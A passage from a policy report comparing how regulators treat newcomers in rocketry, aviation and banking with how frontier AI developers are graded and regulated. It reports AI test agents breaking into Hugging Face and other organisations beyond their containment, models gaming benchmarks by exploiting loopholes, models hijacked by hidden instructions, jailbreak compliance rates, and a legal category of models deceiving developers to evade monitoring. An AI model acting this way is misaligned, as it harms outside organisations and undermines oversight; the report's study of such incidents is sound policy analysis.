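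The draft includes a check for estimates that prove too low. After a failure, the operator compares the number of flights since the previous failure with 1 / (1.5 × the predicted failure probability). For a prediction of 8%, the threshold is 8.3, so two failures eight flights apart would call the method into question. In the FAA's example, the failures were 30 flights apart, so the operator could keep using the method.

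### From a failure probability to a limit on casualties

A high failure probability doesn't stop a newcomer from launching. It enters a calculation of expected casualties, meaning deaths and serious injuries among the public, which must not exceed 1 × 10⁻⁴ per launch. That is one casualty in 10,000 launches on average. In simplified form,

expected casualties = probability of failure × average casualties if the vehicle fails

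The full calculation does this for each kind of failure and each phase of flight, then adds the results.

Suppose that a failure of a rocket would cause 2 × 10⁻⁴ casualties on average. An experienced developer, with a failure probability of 0.40, would have expected casualties of 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ and could launch. A first-time developer with the same rocket on the same path, with a failure probability of 0.86, would have expected casualties of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is over the limit. To launch, it would have to reduce the average casualties from a failure to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, for example by clearing a larger area, choosing a path over fewer people or launching from somewhere else. Every developer has to meet the same limit, but a newcomer has to keep the casualties from a failure lower until its record improves.

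An operator also has to decide when in the flight a failure is most likely. The draft gives the example of a two-stage rocket whose failures are split about evenly between the stages, give or take 10 percentage points. A cautious analysis would assign 60% of the failure probability to whichever stage exposes people more, which is the first stage for a launch from Vandenberg in California and the second for a launch from Cape Canaveral in Florida.

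Another part of the eCFR text depends much less on estimates of the failure probability. Operators must protect the public against rare failures that could hurt many people, and one way to comply is to show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 1 × 10⁻³ casualties on average. Otherwise the operator must be able to end a flight that goes wrong, or satisfy the FAA that the vehicle has proved reliable enough. The system for ending a flight must be highly reliable if a failure could cause more than 1 × 10⁻² casualties, and the requirement is less demanding below that. A newcomer with no record can use the first two options, since it needs only to show what a failure would do or have the means to stop it.

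The FAA and the Air Force had two outside teams review a draft of the 2005 guide. The reviewers judged the method valid given how little data there was, and counted its "justifiable conservative tendencies" among its strengths. One team found that parts of the method did not meet the standards of classical statistics, but thought no method could fully meet them with so few launches.

The FAA proposed several changes to part 450 in October and November 2026. They include simpler paperwork for safety analyses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing*. The later proposals concern when an operator must end a flight and how to assess vehicles that break up on re-entry. None of these changes would end the reliance on earlier launches, but AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* reports that the agency plans a broader overhaul in 2027.

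### Why a fair regulator may still favour incumbents

Rules like these favour established firms, which raises the suspicion that those firms brought them about. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit and use it to keep out competitors. A regulator that serves the industry this way is said to be captured.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, showed in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that a regulator can favour established firms without being captured. In his model of drug approval, the regulator does not know how dangerous a new drug is and learns more as evidence comes in. Approving a harmful drug would damage the regulator's reputation and be hard to undo, but patients press it to act quickly. It therefore waits until the likely danger is low enough to justify approval.

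The value of waiting depends on how much the regulator has left to learn. Suppose it will tolerate a risk of up to 0.4. An established firm's product has a known risk of 0.3, so the regulator gains 0.1 by approving it now and learns nothing by waiting. A newcomer's product is equally likely to have a risk of 0.1 or 0.5, which averages 0.3, so approving it now would also gain 0.1. But if the regulator first finds out which risk it has, it can approve the product only if it is the safer one, gaining 0.3 half the time, or 0.15 on average. The regulator should therefore approve the established firm today and make the newcomer wait, unless the delay reduces that average gain by more than 0.05, even though the two products have the same expected risk.

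Carpenter found another advantage for early entrants. Once patients have one treatment for a disease, they press less hard for the next, so the regulator can take longer to review later applicants. In both cases incumbents benefit even though the regulator isn't trying to favour them.

A captured regulator would approve established firms quickly, but so would one that is learning from firms' records, so quick approval is poor evidence for or against capture. If the regulator is learning, a newcomer's disadvantage should shrink as its record grows, and a newcomer that provides unusually good evidence should be able to shorten the wait. If the regulator is captured, the disadvantage is likely to last. This makes a licence condition that ends after a stated number of accident-free departures easier to defend than one with no end date.

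*Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), by the economist Hayne Leland, examines the case for excluding weak firms altogether from markets in which buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose half of all airlines are careful, and passengers would pay $130 for a seat on a careful airline and $70 for one on a careless airline. If they can't tell which is which, they will pay about $100. Careful airlines, which spend $105 per seat, will then leave the market, and only careless airlines, which spend $60, will remain. A minimum standard that keeps careless airlines out lets the careful ones charge $130. Each seat is then worth $25 more than it costs, compared with $10 when only careless airlines remained.

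The standard can also harm buyers who would rather have a cheap, low-quality service than none, because it removes that option. Leland found that a standard is most likely to help when buyers care a great deal about quality and little about price, when quality is cheap to provide, and when few people want the low-quality version. His argument concerns harm to customers. The case for a standard is stronger when the people at risk are outsiders, such as those living under a rocket's path, because they have no say in the price and cannot choose a safer company.

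Leland also asked what happens when an industry sets its own minimum standard. He found that the standard could be too low or too high, but he saw reasons to expect it to be too high, since excluding competitors lets the remaining firms charge more. Incumbents have less room to raise the standard when it uses counted failures, as the launch rule does, but they could still influence which earlier firms count as similar, how heavily to weight them and how much to add for caution. The 2005 guide adds caution by using the top of the confidence interval instead of the observed failure rate, which cuts the number of casualties allowed from a first-time developer's failure by about 15%.

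## The safety records of new and established AI developers

The FAA judges a first-time rocket builder starting from the record of earlier newcomers. A regulator would struggle to do the same for a new AI developer, because it is hard to say which AI companies are new and no public count shows how often any of them has failed. The public evidence is a short list of disclosed incidents, the companies' own publications, and some outside grades and tests.

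### Almost everyone is new

The table covers the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

| Developer | Founded | First major release | Years since that release, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | GPT-3, June 2020 | 6.5 |
| Meta | 2013 (its AI laboratory) | Llama, February 2023 | 3.8 |
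| Google DeepMind | 2010 (DeepMind) | Bard, March 2023 | 3.7 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | 3.7 |
| Z.ai | 2019 | ChatGLM, March 2023 | 3.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | Tongyi Qianwen, April 2023 | 3.7 |
| Mistral | 2023 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | 3.2 |
| xAI | 2023 | Grok, November 2023 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | DeepSeek LLM, November 2023 | 3.1 |

Under GAO's five-year cut-off for airlines, counted here from the first major release, eight of the nine developers are still new, and OpenAI is the only established developer to compare them with. Under the FDIC's former seven-year period for new banks, OpenAI would also be new. These classifications could change if the count started from a different release. Several of the companies had published earlier research models, and OpenAI would be past the seven-year period if counted from GPT-2, which it released in stages during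 2019.

A division by years since founding is more usable. With a five-year cut-off, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek are new and the other six developers are established. Anthropic is past the cut-off by about a year.

A company's founding date is only a rough guide to its experience. Google, Meta and Alibaba were large technology companies long before they released a chatbot. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Mistral's came from Google DeepMind and Meta. The companies most like a future licence applicant are younger still, such as Safe Superintelligence (founded in 2024) and Thinking Machines Lab (2025). The institute has not graded either of them.

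### What an accident rate for AI would need

Aviation has a definition of an accident that every airline must use. The nearest equivalent for AI is the "critical safety incident" in recent California and New York laws. The Future of Life Institute summarises the four events it covers:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this causes death or injury
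- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Many of the cases that worry people would fall outside this list. If an AI system broke into another company's computers and injured nobody, the break-in would count only if it also involved that kind of deception. A suicide that a family blames on a chatbot would probably not count.

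California gives developers 15 days to report such an incident, and New York's law will give them 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The United States has no general federal reporting duty. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that in October a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, assigned one official to establish ways to report incidents. After the November elections, Wiblin still listed mandatory reporting to Congress among the measures that might win a large majority, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

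The companies' own commitments to notify outside bodies are uneven. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, although it regularly publishes reports on people who misuse its models. The institute found no commitment by xAI or Mistral to notify governments. DeepSeek, like other Chinese providers, must report unlawful content and user misuse to the authorities, but those rules were not written for catastrophic failures.

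Even with an agreed definition, rates could not be calculated from public data, because AI developers do not publish any measure of activity comparable to the departures that airlines report or the miles that truckers report. The right measure would also depend on the harm. For people hurt by chatbots it might be the number of conversations, and for break-ins by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) it might be the hours that agents spend working with access to tools.

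Nobody has published real figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose an established developer's agents run for 200 million hours in a year and cause four incidents, while a newcomer's run for 2 million hours and cause none. The established developer has 0.02 incidents per million hours. By the rule of three, the newcomer's true rate could be as high as 1.5 per million, or 75 times the established rate. If the newcomer were as safe as the established developer, it would have a 96% chance of a year without incidents, so we can learn almost nothing from its clean record.

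### The incidents of 2026

The best-known incident occurred between 11 and 13 July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although the test should have kept them isolated from one another. Anyone compiling safety records would have to decide whether to count this as one incident or about 700.

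On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

The cases at Google and Meta mostly concern harm to users, and courts have not settled what the chatbots contributed. In 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had driven his adult son to suicide. Google replied that Gemini had referred the son to a crisis line many times. Google was also a defendant in five suits that families brought over chatbots made by another company, Character.AI. Those suits were settled in 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. The state had accused Meta of letting minors use romantic chatbots,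 but Meta had asked the court to keep chatbots out of the trial, so the verdict may not belong in a record of AI failures.

OpenAI faces similar suits. Twelve of its employees reportedly flagged a user's conversations and recommended telling the police, but the company only closed the account. The user went on to kill eight people in Canada. After the shooting, OpenAI apologised and promised to make its rules for contacting the police more flexible.

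Newcomers had incidents too. Researchers estimated that xAI's Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, about 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI first blamed users, then announced restrictions that investigators found did not cover its separate app. Researchers also found that anyone on the internet could access a DeepSeek database of more than a million records, including users' chats. Hackers stole some of Mistral's source code.

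### Worse conduct or more activity

Most of these incidents involve established developers. The Future of Life Institute's list of major incidents, which stops at 3 June 2026, has about 16 entries if the five settled suits count as one. Twelve concern the six established companies and four concern the three newcomers. The established companies therefore account for three-quarters of the entries, only slightly more than their two-thirds share of the companies listed. The July disclosures add one case each for OpenAI and Anthropic. If every developer had been equally likely to have such a case, there would have been a 44% chance that both cases involved established companies.

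The comparison also doesn't adjust for how widely each company's products are used. OpenAI and Google have far more users than Mistral, so they would face more lawsuits over chatbots even if every conversation carried the same risk. xAI, the newcomer that could offer its chatbot to the users of a large social network, had one of the largest incidents on the list.

The break-ins at Hugging Face and Anthropic's three organisations also depended on developers' activity, because both happened while a developer was testing what its models could do. A company that never tests its agents' hacking ability cannot have an accident during such a test, but it may unknowingly release a dangerous model. The institute found large gaps in xAI's testing and almost nothing to assess from DeepSeek or Mistral.

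Differences in disclosure also affect these records, but they are only part of the explanation. Anthropic announced its own breaches, and a less open company might have stayed silent. But some incidents become public whoever causes them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack it suffered before OpenAI had identified the attackers. Nobody has publicly tied a comparable attack to a newcomer, but this is only slight evidence in the newcomers' favour, because their agents may have had fewer chances to cause one.

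More activity and more testing are therefore the more likely reasons that established developers have the longer list of incidents, but they do not excuse those incidents. An evaluation that reaches a real organisation is a failure of basic containment, and Anthropic's evaluations had been doing this since April. Both companies had published safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will identify and limit severe risks, but these did not prevent the breaches.

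The gap in disclosure may soon widen. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*, OpenAI has announced that it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, meaning outside testers who work inside the company. If only the largest developers admit such testers, their recorded incidents will rise relative to the newcomers' even if nobody's conduct changes. This detection bias would make the newcomers look better, the opposite of its effect on large new airlines.

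### What the companies publish and who tests them

Accident counts cannot settle the question, but outsiders can observe how the companies prepare. The next table uses the Future of Life Institute's evidence up to 3 June 2026. Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

| Developer | Published safety framework | Reports dangerous-capability tests | Reports outside testing before release | Answered the institute's survey | Score and grade |
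|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | No | Little or nothing | No | Yes | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Little or nothing | No | No | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI (newcomer) | Yes | Some | No | No | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek (newcomer) | No | Little or nothing | No | No | 0.47 (F) |
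| Mistral (newcomer) | No | Little or nothing | No | No | 0.33 (F) |

Four of the six established developers have published a safety framework, compared with one of the three newcomers, xAI. xAI's framework doesn't name anyone with the authority to act on its risk thresholds. Mistral, another newcomer, hasn't published a framework, although it committed to doing so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Z.ai, an established company, made the same commitment and hasn't published one either.

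New and established developers also differ in outside testing. Before release, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested GPT-5.5. Google and Meta used private testers. None of the newcomers reported any outside testing before release.

The established companies' testing also had limits. At OpenAI and Google, the longest continuous access any outside tester had was between two and three weeks. OpenAI said outsiders finished testing only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. None of the nine companies reported hiring an independent expert to check its safety evaluations.

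### The institute's grades

Seven AI researchers and governance specialists graded the companies in six areas, covering 37 indicators. The areas are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Reviewers graded only the areas they knew, chose their own weights for the indicators, and used an absolute scale on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The Future of Life Institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, then averaged the areas. It published the results in July 2026, and its website still listed that edition in early December.

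The three newcomers took the last three places. If rank were unrelated to age, the chance of this would be 1 in 84. The pattern also holds within countries, which matters because Chinese companies work under different rules about what to publish. xAI scored lowest of the five American-owned developers, and DeepSeek scored lowest of the three Chinese ones.

However, the size of the gap depends on how one company, Anthropic, is classified. The newcomers averaged 0.48 and the established developers 1.67, a difference of 1.19 points. With a seven-year cut-off, Anthropic would count as a newcomer. The newcomers' average would then rise to 1.03 and the established average would fall to 1.47, reducing the difference to 0.44. Anthropic is the youngest of the six established developers and has the highest score of all nine, so the scores do not rise steadily with age.

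The grades also depend heavily on openness. The five companies that answered the institute's survey have the five highest scores, and none of the newcomers answered it. xAI, which answered the survey for the previous edition but not this one, fell from fourth place to seventh. Disclosing little would lower a newcomer's grade and shorten its list of known incidents without making it any safer or more dangerous.

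Grades for current harms, which cover benchmark tests of the models, privacy and major incidents, depend least on whether a developer publishes documents. In this area xAI and Mistral received an F and DeepSeek a D−. Five of the six established developers scored higher than all three, and the sixth, Meta, tied with DeepSeek. The newcomers' low scores therefore don't come only from a failure to publish, although the reviewers cautioned that benchmark scores understate real harm.

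Mistral, which placed last, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, so it gives up much of its control over how people use them. But Z.ai also releases open models and scored more than twice as high. The index may be biased in another way, because one indicator is whether a company's people signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which the institute supports.

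xAI and DeepSeek both fell from a D to an F between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, whereas scores should rise with age if newcomers are learning to be safer. The fall may partly reflect two indicators the institute had added, on incidents and military use, and half a year is a short time to judge a trend.

The established developers scored higher than the newer ones, but their grades were still low. The highest grade was a C+, and no company did better than a D+ on existential safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A regulator that used today's established developers as its benchmark for newcomers would be relying on companies that are lowering some of their own standards.

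### Tests of the models themselves

Testing a model directly avoids relying on incident lists or companies' publications. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, tested a newcomer's models in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). When the testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The difference is too large to come from a few unusual questions. But CAISI was comparing Chinese models with American ones, and anyone could download the DeepSeek models it tested, so the result doesn't show whether the difference is due to DeepSeek being new, being Chinese or releasing its models openly. DeepSeek has since released a new generation of models.

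A newer comparison covers more companies. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks on 1 December 2026. One measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Another measures how often attackers can take over a model by hiding instructions in material it reads.

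| Model | Developer | Cheated | Taken over within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | not given |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI (newcomer) | 50.9% | not given |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | not given | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | not given | 94.3% |

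The newcomer in this table cheated about 12 times as often as Anthropic's models, but a Google model cheated more often than either. The model that did worst on hidden instructions came from Nvidia, a chip company founded in 1993. Open models generally did worse than closed ones, and those from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, a Chinese company founded in 2023, were among the models that cheated most often.

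Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the test in which OpenAI's model came first. The benchmarks also measure behaviour in set scenarios, and nobody yet knows how well a low cheating rate predicts fewer incidents once a model is in use. One Google model had one of the best results and another had one of the worst, so a regulator would learn more from testing the model an applicant wants to release than from the applicant's age.

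## How strict a licence for a new AI developer should be

Airline and bank regulators are stricter with newcomers than with established firms. The US states that regulate frontier AI developers instead put the heaviest duties on the companies with the most revenue, so a new developer has fewer duties than OpenAI or Google.

### The law in December 2026

Neither the European Union nor any US state requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. China comes closest to requiring one. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, though the assessment mainly concerns unlawful content. Several bills in the US Congress would bind frontier developers, but none has become law, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

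*California SB 53* (2025, AGORA copy), in force since January 2026, sets two thresholds. A company that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, publish basic facts about each model it releases, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly tell the state about risks from models they use internally.

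New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. An earlier version defined large developers by computing power, but an amendment substituted California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). Illinois's SB 315 closely follows both laws and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The EU AI Act instead presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares this threshold with the American ones.

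| Law | Who has the main duties | What a developer above the computing threshold but with little revenue must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million of revenue | Report critical incidents within 15 days and publish basic facts about released models |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | Report critical incidents within 72 hours and publish the same facts |
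| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Much the same as in California and New York |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations, whatever the revenue | All the main duties |

Suppose a start-up with no product yet raises $3 billion and trains a model above all of these thresholds. In California it would not need a safety framework, and it would not have to publish anything about the model until release.

New York's rules come closest to a licence. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened a portal for filing these statements. But the Act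 does not let officials reject a statement because a model is unsafe, so this is a registration requirement rather than a licence. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any fees it owes. The yearly fine is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for counting as a large developer.

The start-up in the example would not have to file. It would have to report a critical incident within 72 hours, but the Act's main section on fines names only large developers, so the start-up apparently could not be fined under that section for missing the deadline.

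The revenue test also lags behind growth. A company that earned $450 million in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028 would not count as large until 2029, so it would have the lighter duties throughout 2028. But because the test includes affiliates, a rich company cannot escape the heavier duties by setting up a new subsidiary, as a chameleon trucking company might.

Federal officials may already be blocking models without a licensing law. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, claimed that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) had described a framework for reviewing models before release. The framework was supposed to be voluntary, but it was unclear whether it really was, or which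 models it covered. If the group's claim is right, a newcomer may need permission on terms it cannot read in advance. This would probably hurt a newcomer more than an established developer that deals with the same officials every few months.

The bills before Congress would mostly let the government stop a model, without requiring developers to get permission to start. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). One of the bill's two lead authors was rewriting it in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington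 block unsafe models*, 2026).

### Why the laws spare small companies

California's legislators wrote that they wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that thresholds based on computing power help competition by automatically exempting smaller developers, since the models that use the most computing power cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Computing power is also fairly easy to measure and verify.

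These arguments support exempting small companies, but not every new company is small. A threshold based on computing power exempts companies that cannot afford a large training run. A revenue threshold also exempts companies that have few customers, even if investors have given them billions. Anthropic's policy framework, the basis for a bill it has drafted, would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test would cover a start-up that spends that much on research but has nothing to sell. California could move the same way, because SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year so that the heavier duties fall on "well-resourced" developers.

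Another reason for starting lightly is that nobody yet knows which rules work. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that making rules too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting too long may leave people exposed. They think SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. But the state will collect the least evidence about developers with little revenue, many of them newcomers, whereas the FAA watched new airlines because it knew less about them.

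SB 53 says that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

### Proposals for a licence

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away (Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*). Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed a fuller scheme. Regulators would set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly by licensing frontier models. Under the standards, developers would assess a model's risks before release and let outsiders examine it.

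Later proposals described how a licence might work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would let only developers that submit to oversight train potentially risky systems, and would use access to the newest AI chips as an incentive to take part. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes the FAA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models, and would require a developer to make a safety case, a structured argument that its system will be safe, before starting development. The paper argues that US courts would accept this even if they treated an AI model's output as protected speech, because an approval process gives the developer procedural safeguards.

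*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article published by Common Dreams in the autumn of 2026, called for licensing, independent evaluation, liability and financial backstops for every frontier developer. It argues that liability and insurance work only when a company can pay for the harm afterwards, and that nobody could pay for a catastrophe. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

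All of these would apply to any developer, new or old, that builds a sufficiently powerful system. No one prominent in AI policy seems to advocate stricter terms for newcomers, so the case for them has to come from what airline and bank regulators do. Supporters of lighter terms include the three states, Anthropic, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), whose *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* argues that rules should apply to large developers and not to particular models or uses.

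Others want no licence. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing was not feasible and would benefit incumbents. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* prefers the voluntary commitments that leading companies made at the White House in September 2026, partly because the companies can choose their own auditors without the government licensing them. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to punish companies that break these public commitments. This would not apply to a newcomer that had made no commitments.

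Some scholars hold positions in between. Ho and colleagues (2024), in the *George Washington Law Review*, assessed disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and warned against rushing into heavy regulation that might not serve its purpose. Daniel Carpenter, whose model explains why a fair regulator may favour incumbents, has also doubted that FDA-style approval suits AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that the product being approved is hard to define and that the risks are deeply uncertain. A drug company tests a fixed compound, but an AI developer may keep changing a model after release, and other companies build their own products on it.

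### Sheltering incumbents, and enforcing the rules

Critics suspect that established developers want rules that will keep others out. In September 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, and that this could look like "moat digging" (Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*). This criticism has some force against a licence with stricter terms for newcomers, but much less against the state laws, whose costs fall mainly on the largest companies.

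How much a licence would deter newcomers depends on how much it adds to the cost of entry. If a start-up plans to spend $200 million on training, a condition that costs $2 million adds 1%. Delay could cost far more. A model that waits nine months for approval may be out of date when it reaches customers, and meanwhile the start-up must pay its staff with nothing to sell. A regulator worried about competition should care more about the length of its review than about the paperwork, and could set itself a deadline.

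The other common objection is that a government could not enforce a licence. An unlicensed airline is easy to spot, but a company could train a model in a rented data centre, or in a country without the rule. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a possible answer, in which AI chips could contain a device that blocks them from very large training runs without a cryptographic licence. The authority would issue licences only to developers that had passed an audit, and could revoke them by declining to renew them when they expired. Manufacturers would first have to put such devices in the chips, and older chips would lack them. The scheme would also give someone a remote off-switch for particular companies, which would be a greater risk for start-ups than for companies with powerful allies.

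A licence is unlikely to be both unenforceable and a strong protection for incumbents, because one that nobody can enforce keeps few competitors out. Both objections can still be partly right if newcomers that obey the law pay for the licence while others train in secret or abroad. The licence would then deter the more responsible newcomers and stop few of the dangerous ones, which is the worst result for safety.

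### The four approaches against the older industries' records

Newcomers to the older industries had worse safety records on average, which fits stricter terms for every newcomer, but the records varied widely. Depending on the study, new trucking companies' records were anywhere from 13% worse to twice as bad as those of established companies, and chance could easily explain the 37% gap for new airlines. A few firms also accounted for much of the trouble at new airlines. Regulators can rarely identify the bad firms at the start, which supports watching all newcomers closely but is a weaker argument for making all of them meet costly extra conditions.

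New airlines' incidents peaked in the third year and new banks' failures around the seventh, so a licence that relaxed after a good first year would do so just as the risk was rising. A long strict period would hardly single out any AI developer, since one lasting five years from a company's first major release would still cover eight of the nine best-known developers.

Applying the same rules to every developer above a capability threshold avoids having to define "new". The FAA mostly regulates airlines this way, applying its safety rules to all of them and only giving newcomers extra attention. The weakness of this approach is the threshold, because a developer can't be sure how capable a model will be until it has trained it. Laws therefore use computing power instead, but as methods improve, a smaller training run can produce an equally dangerous model. The Center for Data Innovation,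 a think tank, notes that the European Commission can change the EU's thresholds itself, whereas SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment.

A capability threshold also takes no account of how well a company is run. The best warning signs in the older industries were rapid growth, as at ValuJet, and thin finances, and established companies can show both. According to the article in Common Dreams, Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. The non-cancellable part comes to about $41 billion a year, which the company must pay even if its safety staff want to pause. Nobody has shown that financial pressure makes AI developers less careful, but a regulator that followed the airline evidence would ask established developers about their finances too.

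Lighter terms for small firms make sense if harm grows with activity. Savage estimates that new US airlines in the 1990s caused only about one extra death a year because they flew so little. But newcomers in the older industries got into trouble as they grew. A test based on the previous year's revenue would keep a fast-growing company on the lighter terms at about the time when an airline inspector would start to worry.

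The argument for having no licence is that regulators have rarely shown that strict licensing works. Banks that opened under easy-entry charters did not fail more often, and the crash reduction in Montana came from companies that had volunteered for training. But newcomers did well at first in airlines and banking, which had real entry checks, and not in trucking, which had almost none. Voluntary arrangements also depend on companies choosing to keep volunteering. According to Mondaq, Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, the first time this had happened with a major model.

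The records therefore favour a mixture that none of the four camps proposes: the same basic conditions for every developer above a threshold, closer monitoring of newcomers for several years, and extra conditions for any developer, old or new, that is growing very fast or short of money. For example, a licence could require a fresh review whenever a company's training runs or number of users grew fivefold within a year. The fivefold figure comes from the definition Higgins used for airlines, and there is no evidence that it is right for AI.

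### How far the comparison holds

A new airline flies aircraft that another company designed and the FAA has already certified. A new AI developer makes the product itself, so it is more like a first-time rocket builder, and first-time rocket builders failed far more often than experienced ones. On that comparison, new AI developers might be much more dangerous than established ones. But several AI start-ups were founded by people who had built frontier models elsewhere, so those companies may be closer to the experienced rocket builders.

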